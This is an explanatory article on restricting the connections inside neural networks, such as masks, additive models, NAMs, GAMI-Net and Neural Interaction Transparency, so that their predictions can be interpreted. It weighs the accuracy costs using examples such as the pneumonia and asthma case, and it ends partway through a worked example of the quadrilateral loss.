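# Constraining the connections inside neural networks so that predictions can be explained, and what it costs in accuracy

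## What connections between learned factors are, and when they are spurious

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using examples. The trained function turns inputs, such as a patient's age and blood tests or the preceding words of a sentence, into a prediction. These predictions are often very accurate, but calculating a single one can involve thousands or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the network made that prediction. One response is to explain the trained network from outside. Another is to limit which of its internal variables can influence which others, so that the remaining influence is simple enough to trace. Such limits can reduce accuracy or require more computing power.

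### Layers, weights and hidden units

A neural network computes in stages called layers, each of which holds a list of numbers. The first list is the input. Each number in the next list comes from a hidden unit, which multiplies every number in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ to the total. The most common choice of φ, the ReLU, keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. If each row of a matrix W holds one unit's weights and b lists the units' constants, the layer computes h = φ(Wx + b), where x is the previous layer's list. The output is usually a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, without φ applied.

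In a fully connected network, each unit receives every output of the layer before it. With four inputs and 100 units in the first layer, there are 400 weights, and each unit computes its own weighted sum of all four inputs. Each unit in the second layer then combines the outputs of all 100 units. Training seldom sets a weight to exactly zero, so some path connects every input to every unit.

A *factor* here is any variable the network uses: an input, a hidden unit, a concept that people have a name for, or a direction in the space of the units' values. A *connection* is a path of nonzero weights through which one factor influences another, or through which two factors jointly influence the output. A fully connected network contains every possible connection, so listing them does not explain its predictions.

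### Interactions and entanglement

In the function y = x1x2 + x3x4, with every input between −1 and 1, raising x1 by a half raises y by a half when x2 is 1 and lowers it by a half when x2 is −1. The effect of x1 depends on x2, so adding a curve for x1 to a curve for x2 cannot reproduce it. The value of x3 does not change the effect of x1.

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) define interactions exactly in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*. A set of inputs interacts in a function unless the function equals a sum of terms that each leave out at least one input in the set. In y = x1x2 + x3x4, x1 and x3 do not interact, because the term x1x2 leaves out x3 and the term x3x4 leaves out x1. No such sum exists for x1 and x2, so they interact. The *order* of an interaction is the number of inputs in it, so y has two interactions of order two. The paper's example, x1x2 + sin(x2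 + x3 + x4), has one of order two and one of order three. An interaction of order three can exist only if every pair of inputs in it also interacts.

Order matters for explanation because it determines how easily an effect can be plotted. One input's effect can be plotted as a curve and the joint effect of two as a heat map, but no plot lets a person take in the joint effect of four inputs at a glance.

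Inside a network, interactions come from the bend in the activation function, because a weighted sum alone keeps the effects of its inputs separate. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4), with x2 and x4 held at zero. If x3 is 0, moving x1 from 0 to 1 moves the unit's output from 0 to 1. If x3 is −1, the same move leaves the output at 0. The effect of x1 on this unit therefore depends on x3, although its effect on y does not. The unit has combined two separate pairs into a single interaction of order four.

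Tsang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, call this *entanglement*. A hidden unit entangles two true interactions if nonzero paths reach it from all the inputs of both, and a nonzero path leads from it to the output. An entangled network may still predict y very well, because other units can cancel the unwanted part, but someone who inspects the unit finds a single function of four variables when the data contain two separate functions of two variables each. When the same researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 100 units (roughly 30,500 weights) on this y, nearly every second-layer unit that carried either pair of inputs had entangled both pairs.

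Conversely, the 2017 paper proves that inputs can interact only if some hidden unit receives information from all of them, because the final sum adds its terms without mixing them. Preventing x1 and x3 from reaching the same hidden unit is therefore enough to rule out an interaction between them.

### Masks and the path-product rule

The direct way to remove a connection is to fix its weight at zero. A *mask* does this for chosen connections across a whole layer at once. It is a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as the weight grid, and the network multiplies the two entry by entry before using the weights. *MADE* (Germain, Gregor and colleagues, 2015) uses masks to build a network that predicts each variable in a list from the earlier ones only. The masks block every path from a variable to its own prediction, because the network could otherwise copy the answer.

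A single open path is enough to carry influence, so every path between the two points needs at least one zero. A large network has too many paths to check one by one, but multiplying the masks of successive layers gives a matrix whose entries are the number of open paths from each input to each unit. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Neural Networks for Density Estimation and Causal Inference*, apply the rule to any number of layers and any pattern of permitted dependence, not only the simple ordering used in MADE.

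A network for y = x1x2 + x3x4 can have four units, a1 to a4, in its first hidden layer and two units, b1 and b2, in its second. The masks below keep the pair x1, x2 separate from the pair x3, x4. Rows are the receiving units and columns are the sending units.

```
M1     x1 x2 x3 x4        M2     a1 a2 a3 a4
a1      1  1  0  0        b1      1  1  0  0
a2      1  1  0  0        b2      0  0  1  1
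a3      0  0  1  1
a4      0  0  1  1

M2 × M1     x1 x2 x3 x4
b1           2  2  0  0
b2           0  0  2  2
```

The entry for b1 and x1 is 1·1 + 1·1 + 0·0 + 0·0 = 2, which counts one path through a1 and one through a2. The entry for b1 and x3 is 1·0 + 1·0 + 0·1 + 0·1 = 0, so x3 cannot affect b1 whatever values the weights take. Restoring only the connection from a3 to b1 changes the row for b1 to 2, 2, 1, 1. Both x3 and x4 can then affect b1, so b1 can entangle the pair x1 and x2 with the pair x3 and x4.

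How far to multiply the masks depends on what one wants to show. To show that an input has no influence on the output, one multiplies them all the way through. Here the output adds b1 and b2, so carrying the product one step further gives 2, 2, 2, 2, and every input reaches the output, as it should. To show that two inputs cannot interact, one checks that no hidden unit can be reached from both. A nonzero entry means only that influence is possible, since the weights along the open paths may be tiny or may cancel.

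Masks can be learned as well as designed. *MaskConnect* (2018) describes networks built from modules (blocks of computation) in which training sets the mask's zeros and ones along with the weights, and so selects which earlier modules feed each later one. Unlike a fixed mask, which encodes what someone believed before training, a learned mask reflects which connections helped prediction, and these may or may not match real dependences.

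### Hard and soft constraints

A fixed mask is a *hard constraint*, meaning that it makes the connection impossible. This is guaranteed for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data, so it doesn't need to be tested. But if the designer was wrong and x1 and x3 do interact, the network can't learn the interaction from any amount of data.

A *soft constraint* leaves the connection in place and charges for its use. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. With a soft constraint it minimises

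loss + λ × penalty,

where the penalty grows as the network uses the discouraged connection and λ sets the price. A common choice, the L1 penalty, adds up the absolute sizes of the weights. A connection survives if it reduces the prediction loss by more than it adds in penalty, so strong evidence can overrule the designer. In exchange the guarantee disappears, and someone has to choose λ.

A penalty also has to target the right quantity. Tsang, Liu and colleagues tried the L1 penalty and the related L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, on the two-pair function. Both could keep the pairs apart in the first hidden layer but did very little in the second. This is unsurprising because both penalize the size of weights rather than interactions, and a unit can entangle two pairs using small weights. The distinction between hard and soft constraints is also not sharp. A penalty can act on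 adjustable gates that settle at exactly zero during training, which removes those connections from the finished network as completely as a mask would.

### Three meanings of "spurious"

Researchers who restrict connections often say they want to remove the spurious ones. "Spurious" has three meanings in this literature, and a method that addresses one kind of spurious connection may not address another.

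**An interaction absent from the true function.** The four-way interaction in the ReLU unit above is spurious in this sense if it remains in the network's output. Tsang and colleagues (2017) describe a common cause. Most data contain main effects, which are the separate influences of single inputs, and a network that models several of them through shared units can create interactions between them. Their remedy is to add a small network for each input to model its main effect separately. *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (2020) requires that large values of any measure of interaction strength correspond to true interactions rather than spurious ones. This can be tested on synthetic data, where the true function is known, but not on hospital records, where it is unknown.

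In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, due to chance or to a third variable that drives both of the correlated ones. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between them is spurious, yet brightness would still predict the tides fairly well. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the term for a pattern that is real in the data but misleading in use. Of the 287 papers Bell and Wang examined, only 12 used a causal definition. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it fails on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80), or is one a person would not use (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

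The best-known case is a mid-1990s project across several American institutions, which tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the results. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler model that gives each input a single weight. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) But the project also tested a system that learned if-then rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

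The pattern was real in the data. According to Caruana and colleagues, patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a model had used this pattern to decide whom to admit, asthmatics would have been sent home because of their lower death rate, without the care that produced it.

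The rule exposed the problem because it was one line that a doctor could read and find absurd. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern somewhere in their weights. They could have fixed that mistake by dropping the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they kept the networks out of a clinical trial because the networks might have learned similar patterns that no rule had revealed. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy is protective. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that anyone could find and change.

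Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, using an *additive model*, which sums a separate curve for each input, called a *shape function*, plus a few heat maps for pairs of inputs. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original researchers had not noticed these two effects, which Caruana and colleagues suspect have the same explanation. A user can delete such a term or redraw it by hand. The model gave up little accuracy to be readable. With pairs, it reached an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression, which the old neural networks had beaten by about 0.02.

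The intensive-care explanation is plausible, though probably not the only one. *Community-Acquired Pneumonia among Patients with COPD in Spain from 2016 to 2019*, a study of hospital records, also found that asthma was associated with fewer deaths in hospital, this time among women with chronic obstructive lung disease. It gives selection bias and milder illness at admission as possible reasons. Someone who reads a shape function can see that a pattern is suspicious, but needs other evidence to find out why it exists.

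The asthma pattern also passes the test that Bell and Wang found to be the most popular, because it holds on new patients as long as hospitals keep treating asthmatics the same way. An ordinary test on held-out records would therefore not have revealed a problem. Whether the pattern is spurious depends on what the model is used to decide. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

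**Features that share units can be linked by accidental weights.** A network can store more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the space of unit values and letting the directions overlap. This is called *superposition*. Suppose two units store three features, at angles of 120 degrees to one another. Any later unit that reads the first feature along its direction also picks up −0.5 times each of the others, since −0.5 is the cosine of 120 degrees. These links come from the overlap rather than from the data. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) describe them as essentially noise, which makes the loss worse or at least does not improve it. In a small language model studied in the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the largest direct weight from the word fragment "IN"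 favours "utions" as the next fragment, a sequence that never occurs in the training text.

### Stating the cost

Most claims about what a constraint costs take one of three forms, and the numbers are hard to convert into one another.

*Error at equal size* compares a constrained and an unconstrained model of the same size on data that neither has seen. This is natural for tables of patients or houses, but "size" can mean the number of units or the number of weights. The masks in the worked example leave all six hidden units and keep 12 of the 24 weights between the inputs and the second layer. The masked network therefore has half the weights of a full network with six units, but more units than a full network with 12 weights. A paper that reports only the error may have made either comparison.

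*Loss at equal compute* fixes the number of arithmetic operations instead. Language-model researchers prefer it and measure the loss in nats, as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next fragment of text. A rise of 0.1 nats means that this probability fell by about 10 percent on average. In the tiny language model just mentioned, deleting the 70 percent of direct weights with the least effect raised the loss by 0.01 nats, and deleting 85 percent raised it by 0.1. Deleting weights with a mask does not automatically save compute, because the weight grid keeps its shape and ordinary hardware still multiplies by the zeros.

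*Compute at equal loss* is how many times more compute the constrained model needs to match the unconstrained model's loss, either by being larger or by training for longer. The same gap can look much larger when measured this way. Suppose loss falls slowly, in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. A constrained model whose loss is 10 percent higher then needs about 6.7 times the compute to close the gap, because 1.1 to the power 20 is about 6.7.

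All three depend on the data used for the comparison. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove for a class of regression problems that reliance on a spurious correlation trades off against test loss, so relying on one can improve performance on data that resemble the training data. Deleting the asthma term would probably lower the AUC a little on patients from the same hospitals, and a table of accuracy losses would include that drop.

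## Networks built so that inputs cannot interact

The pneumonia model whose asthma term a user could read and delete belongs to a family that statisticians call generalized additive models, or GAMs. With inputs x1 to xp, a GAM has the form

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fp(xp).

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, b is a constant, and each shape function f takes exactly one input. The link function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which the contributions add up. For a yes-or-no outcome, this scale is usually the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Suppose b is −2 and a patient's age adds 0.8, blood pressure 0.3 and smoking 0.5. The total is −0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 40 percent. Listing these contributions and the constant explains the prediction exactly, because it is calculated from them alone.

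Each input's effect is independent of the other inputs only on the scale that g defines. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises one patient's risk from 50 to 73 percent, but another's from 5 to 12.5 percent. A doctor who thinks in percentages will therefore see the effect of smoking vary from patient to patient, even though the smoking term is the same for everyone.

### One subnetwork per input

Statisticians fitted the first GAMs in the 1980s with splines, which are smooth curves joined from short polynomial pieces. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) traces the later history. In 2012 researchers began to build the curves from many small decision trees, the method used by the explainable boosting machine (EBM), now a standard tool. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues used a small neural network for each curve and called the result a neural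 additive model (NAM).

Each subnetwork in a NAM takes one number, passes it through a few hidden layers and returns one number. The model's output is the sum of these results, and training adjusts all the subnetworks together to reduce its error. The paths from x1 and x2 meet only at the final addition, so the two inputs cannot interact. To plot a shape function, one feeds a range of values into its subnetwork and graphs the results.

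This guarantee prevents a NAM from learning some functions. For example, a NAM cannot learn anything useful about y = x1x2 + x3x4 when the inputs are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. The effect of x1 is zero when averaged over x2, and the same is true of the other inputs within their pairs, so the best additive prediction is zero everywhere.

Adding a subnetwork for every pair of inputs lets a model represent interactions between two inputs, and people can still read each pair's output as a heat map. But D inputs form D(D−1)/2 pairs, or 4,950 for 100 inputs. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with all pairs ran out of memory above about 100 inputs, on a processor with 80 gigabytes. Models whose subnetworks each take one input began to slow down only above 1,000 inputs. An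 existing method, the neural basis model, trains a single network that produces a set of basic curves, and builds each input's shape function as its own weighted sum of them. This needs fewer weights but not much less arithmetic. Kishimoto and colleagues instead fix the number of subnetworks in advance and let training choose their inputs. Each subnetwork starts with a weighted average of all the inputs, and training gradually shifts all the weight onto a single input.

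### From weighted sums to chosen pairs

The explainable neural network, or xNN, which Vaughan and colleagues proposed in 2018, predates the NAM and is less strict. It gives each subnetwork a weighted sum of the inputs:

g(E[y]) = μ + β1h1(w1·x) + ... + βkhk(wk·x).

Each w is a list of weights, w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, h is the curve that the subnetwork computes from that sum, and β sets the size of the curve's contribution. Inputs can interact in this model. For example, two subnetworks that each learn a parabola can reproduce the product x1x2, because it equals (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4. The design limits the number of curves a person has to look at, but each curve is a function of a weighted sum of inputs.

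These mixtures tend to overlap. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints*, trained a basic xNN on simulated data that contained one sine wave, and it split the wave between two similar components. They added three restrictions:

- **Sparsity.** L1 penalties push most of the weights in each mixture, and most of the sizes β, towards zero.
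- **Orthogonality.** If one multiplies the weights of two mixtures entry by entry and adds up the products, the result must be zero. This is a hard constraint, and it stops two subnetworks from using the same mixture.
- **Smoothness.** A penalty on the squared second derivative of each curve discourages wiggles.

With these restrictions, the xNN recovered all four true components of the simulated data, and its accuracy hardly suffered. Yang and colleagues tested it on six simulated functions, four of which did not have the xNN's form. The noise in the data made 1.0 the lowest achievable error. With 10,000 examples, the restricted xNN's errors ranged from 1.002 to 1.030, while an ordinary network's ranged from 1.011 to 1.030.

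A mixture such as 0.7 times income minus 0.7 times debt still has no everyday meaning, and the same three researchers went back to the original inputs a year later. *GAMI-Net* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2020) gives each input its own subnetwork and adds subnetworks for a limited number of input pairs. The first stage of training fits the single-input curves, ranks them by how much they vary over the data, and keeps the smallest top-ranked set whose validation loss is within 1 percent of the best. The second stage fits shallow trees to the remaining errors to rank the candidate pairs, trains subnetworks for at most 20 of them, and prunes these in the same way. The third stage retrains everything that is left.

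A pair of inputs is a candidate only if at least one of them kept its own curve. This rule, which statisticians call *heredity*, shortens the search. Dropping it made almost no difference to accuracy in the paper's tests.

GAMI-Net also has to decide what belongs in a curve and what belongs in a heat map. If x1 and x2 are independent and both average 0.5, the product x1x2 can appear as one heat map, or as

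0.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 0.25 + (x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5),

which is two straight lines, a constant and a different heat map. The predictions are identical but a reader would draw different conclusions about x1. GAMI-Net trains the curves first, then penalises the average product of each curve and its heat map over the data, so that the heat map contains only what the curves cannot express. On records of 45,211 bank clients, the usual penalty left the AUC at 0.933, against 0.923 for an ordinary network. Making the penalty ten times stronger lowered it to 0.9185. The separation that makes the plots easier to interpret can therefore carry its own accuracy cost.

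GAMI-Net settles on its candidate pairs before it trains them. Ibrahim, Afriat and colleagues (2023), in *GRAND-SLAMIN*, let training make the choice. Every curve and every pair has a gate z, which moves between 0 and 1 and ends at exactly one or the other, and each open gate adds to the loss. The structural rule is a formula for the number that multiplies a pair's heat map:

- no rule: zjk
- weak hierarchy: (zj + zk − zjzk) × zjk
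- strong hierarchy: zj × zk × zjk

Under the strong rule, closing the gate of either input removes every pair that includes it. Under the weak rule, both inputs' gates must close. (The shape functions here are soft trees, which are decision trees with gradual branches, rather than subnetworks.)

The strong rule can greatly reduce the number of inputs a model uses. On a dataset about customers who leave a company, it cut the number from 19 to 12, with an AUC of 0.924 against 0.920 for an EBM with pairs. On bankruptcy data with 95 inputs, the median number used fell to 7, but the AUC was also lower, at 0.905 against 0.939 for the EBM. In a test on bicycle rentals, the curves varied least between training runs under the strong rule.

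### Polynomials and the credit-scoring challenge

Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, limit interactions by algebra instead of wiring. Squaring a weighted sum produces only squares and products of two inputs: (x1 + x2)² is x1² + 2x1x2 + x2². Their model, SPAM, adds up a constant, an ordinary weighted sum and several squared ones:

P(x) = b + u0·x + λ1(u1·x)² + ... + λr(ur·x)².

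Every input enters every sum, but because the sums are only squared, inputs can interact only in pairs. Multiplying out the squares gives the weight of each pair. Adding cubed sums would allow interactions among three inputs, and each higher power would allow one more input to interact.

This method needs far fewer weights when there are many inputs. One of the paper's datasets, a collection of newsgroup posts, has 146,016 inputs and therefore about 10.7 billion pairs, but a hundred squared sums would cover them all with 14.6 million weights. However, the pairs' weights are no longer independent, so the method relies on the interactions in the data following a small number of patterns. A neural version first passes each input through its own subnetwork, so it can learn curves as well as products.

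The paper's results show how much the loss of accuracy depends on the data. In CoverType, a dataset of 581,012 patches of forest, the task is to predict the type of tree cover. A NAM got 73.6 percent right and an ordinary network 96.9 percent. The neural SPAM reached 77.7 percent with pairwise interactions and 88.6 percent with third-order interactions. Giving each input eight curves instead of one raised the third-order model to 94.1 percent, so part of the remaining gap came from the curves rather than from missing interactions. The same change raised the NAM only to 75.5 percent.

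A dataset from a 2018 public challenge in explainable machine learning is at the other extreme. FICO, an American credit-scoring company, released 10,459 records about home-equity credit lines, with 23 inputs each. Dubey and colleagues found that a NAM did slightly better than an ordinary network, with an AUC of 0.799 against 0.794. Plain logistic regression scored 0.791 and the best SPAM 0.802. Choosing the additive model over the ordinary network would not have reduced performance, although complicated models evidently had little to gain on this data.

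Agus Sudjianto worked in the corporate model risk group of Wells Fargo, a large American bank, when he co-wrote the 2019 xNN paper and the GAMI-Net paper. This is some evidence that lenders wanted readable networks, but it does not show that any lender uses them to approve loans.

### Different curves, same predictions

Reading a shape function as a fact about the world assumes that the same data could not have produced a different one. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways this assumption fails. The first is harmless, since adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Software removes this ambiguity by shifting each curve to average zero.

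Correlated inputs cause a more serious problem. If x1 and x2 are always equal, the models 2x1 + 0x2 and 5x1 − 3x2 give the same predictions, but the second appears to show that x2 lowers the outcome. Real inputs are rarely identical, but different models can still give nearly the same predictions whenever some curve of one input is close to a sum of curves of the others, which statisticians call *concurvity*. Flexible curves make concurvity more likely, so NAMs are more exposed to it than linear models.

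An experiment in the paper shows how little the data may reveal about which inputs affect an outcome. The outcome depended directly on three inputs, X1, X5 and X6. X3 had no direct effect, but X5 was the square of X3 plus a little noise. A NAM trained on the three true inputs had an error of 0.528, and one trained on X1, X3 and X6 had an error of 0.539, with a spread of about 0.01 between runs. A person who saw only the second model would conclude that X3 matters and might never learn about X5.

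This also affects repairs. If the pneumonia records had also listed prescriptions for inhalers, the model could have divided the spurious benefit of asthma between the two inputs, and deleting the asthma curve would have removed only part of that benefit.

One remedy adds a penalty on the correlation between the outputs of the shape functions. When two inputs are identical, the model then uses only one of them, chosen arbitrarily. Zhang and colleagues also tried the penalty on two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 whose true function included an interaction. The curves became less correlated as the penalty grew, but they still depended on each other nonlinearly, so the separate effect of each input remained hard to read. Orthogonality in an xNN has a similar limitation, because two orthogonal lists of weights can still give correlated sums when the inputs are correlated.

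Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) take another approach in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*. They approximate the whole set of sparse GAMs that predict almost as well as the best one, and let an expert search it. Zhang and colleagues consider this the best compromise at present. I think an expert who knows how the inputs came about should choose among these models, because their prediction errors are too similar to choose by.

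### Separating interactions inside one network

In the designs above, each term has its own subnetwork or formula from the start. In 2018, Tsang and colleagues instead began with an ordinary network and trained it to sort the interactions into separate parts.

They were responding to the entanglement on y = x1x2 + x3x4, which L1 and L2 penalties had not prevented in the second layer. Setting small weights to zero afterwards had not helped at any threshold they used.

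Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT) divides the hidden layers into blocks. Each block has its own units in every hidden layer, and the blocks' outputs are combined only in the final sum. The first weight matrix still connects every input to every block. If training removes enough of these connections that each block receives only two inputs, the network becomes a sum of functions of two inputs each.

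NIT cuts connections using a gate for each pair of block and input. The gate multiplies all the weights from that input into that block, so a gate of 0 removes the input from the block. Because training works by small adjustments, it cannot handle a gate that jumps from 1 to 0. NIT therefore draws the gates from adjustable probability distributions, which can change gradually but still produce exact zeros. The sum of the gates for block i, called ki, estimates how many inputs the block uses.

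The regulariser has two terms:

max(largest ki − K, 0) + λ × (k1 + ... + kB) / (number of blocks in use).

The first term is zero if no block uses more than K inputs. Otherwise, it grows with the number of inputs above K in the largest block. The second term is the average number of inputs per block in use, so it favours smaller interactions even when no block exceeds K.

Suppose K is 2, one block receives x1, x2 and x3, another receives x3 and x4, and a third receives nothing. The first term is 3 − 2 = 1 and the second is λ × 5/2. Closing the gate from x3 to the first block reduces the first term to 0 and the second to λ × 4/2. This leaves exactly the two true pairs, x1 with x2 and x3 with x4.

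NIT begins a second phase once the largest block is within the cap and has stopped changing. It freezes the gates into a fixed mask, drops the regulariser, resets the weights and trains only for accuracy. On the two-pair function, this procedure separated the pairs at every threshold, with an error of 0.0013, similar to the ordinary network's.

Tsang and colleagues then used 20 blocks on four real datasets. The table compares NIT with a GAM that has only single-input curves and with an unconstrained, fully connected network. It gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) for house prices and bicycle rentals, in standard deviations of the outcome (lower is better), and the AUC for the other two datasets (higher is better).

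| Dataset | GAM | NIT, lowest cap | NIT, highest cap | Unconstrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing (RMSE) | 0.506 | 0.448 (K = 2) | 0.43 (K = 4) | 0.445 |
| Bike Sharing (RMSE) | 0.55 | 0.31 (K = 2) | 0.240 (K = 4) | 0.22 |
| MIMIC-III, return to intensive care (AUC) | 0.75 | 0.76 (K = 2) | 0.77 (K = 6) | 0.771 |
| CIFAR-10, cat or deer (AUC) | 0.829 | 0.849 (K = 10) | 0.860 (K = 20) | 0.860 |

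Allowing inputs to interact only in pairs was enough to match the unconstrained network on house prices, within the margin of error, and nearly enough on the hospital records. On bicycle rentals, even allowing interactions among up to four inputs left the error about 9 percent higher than the unconstrained network's.

The hospital model with K = 2 best shows the method's value. On one split of the data, the complete model consisted of six curves and four heat maps, drawn from 40 inputs. Oddly, the predicted chance of readmission dropped sharply as a patient's lowest temperature approached 40°C, and it fell as a score of organ failure rose. Tsang and colleagues found both patterns in the records. They did not establish the cause, but patients who die cannot be readmitted, which might explain both patterns.

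The photographs, however, have 3,072 inputs each, one for every colour value of every pixel. The constrained network needed a cap of 20 to match the unconstrained one exactly, although a cap of 15 came within the margin of error. A function of 20 inputs is not readable in any ordinary sense. Even if each colour value could only be dark or bright, a table of the function's outputs would need 1,048,576 rows. One can plot the output against two inputs while holding the other 18 fixed, but the plot may change completely when those 18 change.

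An auditor could still list the inputs that have no effect on the prediction. Twenty blocks with at most 20 inputs each can use no more than 400 of the 3,072 colour values, so at least 2,672 have no effect. The auditor could also list which inputs never share a block and therefore never interact. These lists would help rule out some explanations, but they would not explain why the network mistook a cat for a deer. The benchmark is also undemanding, because fully connected networks are poor at recognising photographs compared with networks designed for images.

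NIT takes longer to train as the number of inputs or blocks grows, and finding the best K means training again for each value. The blocks are also not guaranteed to capture the true interactions. Tsang and colleagues tried a version without blocks. It puts gates on every layer and multiplies them along the paths to count each unit's inputs. On bicycle rentals, this version reached an error of 0.26 with interactions of up to order six, while the block version reached the same error with interactions of up to order three.

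### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly agree with the 2018 pattern, though they compare against stronger models. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that NAMs beat classical GAMs but often trail transformer networks for tables and XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many decision trees. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), GAMs lose accuracy where high-order interactions dominate but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly on small datasets.

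The broadest comparison, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. When the task was to predict a number, EBMs and symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula) ranked highest fairly consistently, and a dataset's characteristics helped to predict the ranking. The methods had no stable ranking when the task was to predict a category, and standard measures of a dataset's complexity did not help to predict which would do best. A practitioner with a classification problem therefore has to try several methods.

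Predicting bicycle rentals has become a standard test, so results can be compared across years. In 2018, allowing pairs in a tree-based GAM cut the error from 0.55 to 0.307. In the GAMI-Net paper, the error fell from 100 rentals an hour with single-input curves to 54 with pairs, compared with 43 for an ordinary network. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, found a fall from 100 to 49 with EBMs. Pairs removed about half the error in all three sets of experiments. Commuting probably explains this, since rentals peak at about 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and a model without pairs has to add the same daily curve to Saturdays as to Mondays. On a diabetes dataset, however, Koike found that pairs raised the AUC only from 0.829 to 0.831.

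Other recent work loosens the additive structure. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) keeps a fully connected network and penalises departures from additivity during training. *Neural Additive Experts* (2026) gives each input several small networks, four in the main experiments, and learns how to route between them. This design needs more computation than a NAM but less than a model with a subnetwork for every pair of inputs, especially when there are many inputs.

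Koike mainly objects that pairwise models are readable only in principle. With its default settings, an EBM may use five pairs for every input, so it can produce up to 65 heat maps for the 13 inputs in the bicycle data. Many of these maps have irregular contours that nobody can check against what they know. His alternative, BAM, restricts each heat map to a single smooth hill or valley and learns which two inputs each map uses.

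With three such terms, a BAM's prediction about a passenger on the Titanic can be explained in one line. The constant is −0.010 and the terms contribute 0.005, −2.012 (for adults in the lower class) and 0.097, for a total of about −1.92 on the log-odds scale, or a 13 percent chance of survival. With 15 terms, BAM's error on bicycle rentals was 66, much lower than that of a GAM with single-input curves but well above the 49 of an EBM with pairs. On California house prices, its error was 0.589, worse than the 0.550 of an EBM without any pairs.

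## Penalising interactions during training

Additive architectures rule out interactions before training starts. The alternative is to train an ordinary fully connected (dense) network with a loss that penalises interactions between its inputs. This soft constraint needs a measure of interaction that training can gradually reduce, and the most obvious measure fails for the most common kind of network.

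### Why second derivatives fail

For a smooth function, the mixed second derivative with respect to x1 and x2 measures how quickly the slope in x1 changes with x2. It is 1 everywhere for x1x2 and 0 everywhere for x1 + x2, so its square looks like a natural penalty.

But a network of ReLU units divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a weighted sum within each one, so its slopes are constant inside a region and jump at the border. The bend in ReLU(x1 + x2) makes its two inputs interact, yet the mixed second derivative is zero on both sides of the bend. A penalty on that derivative is therefore zero at practically every data point, so training has nothing to reduce. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SmoothHess* that averaging the derivative over random nearby points also gives zero, because those points almost never fall exactly on a border.

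People who analyse trained networks get around this by smoothing. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a similar function with a rounded corner. Torop and colleagues leave the units unchanged and smooth the network's output by averaging it over random changes to the input.

*The Hessian Penalty* (Peebles, Peebles and colleagues, 2020) penalises interactions during the training of networks that generate images from a short list of random numbers. The aim is for each number to control one aspect of the image. The method moves all the numbers by 0.1 at once, each up or down at random, and measures how sharply the output bends along that direction. Without interactions, the bending is the same whichever numbers go up or down, so the penalty is the variance of the bending across a few random choices. In a network trained on shoe photographs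 and outline drawings, one of the 12 numbers came to control whether the image was a drawing or a photograph. However, in a ReLU network, such a short step can detect an interaction only if it crosses a border between linear regions.

### Comparing four points

Antonio Di Cecco's *The Quadrilateral Loss*, from July 2026, measures interactions over longer distances. It takes two records from the data, x and a partner x′, and chooses one input i. Swapping the two records' values of input i gives two more points. The quadrilateral residual combines the network's outputs at all four:

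Qi = f(x) − f(x with input i from x′) − f(x′ with input i from x) + f(x′).

The first two terms give the effect of changing input i while the other inputs keep their values from x. The last two give the effect of the reverse change while the other inputs keep their values from x′. If input i has the same effect in both settings, the two differences cancel.

Swapping the first coordinates of x = (1, 2) and its partner (3, 5) gives two new points, (3, 2) and (1, 5).

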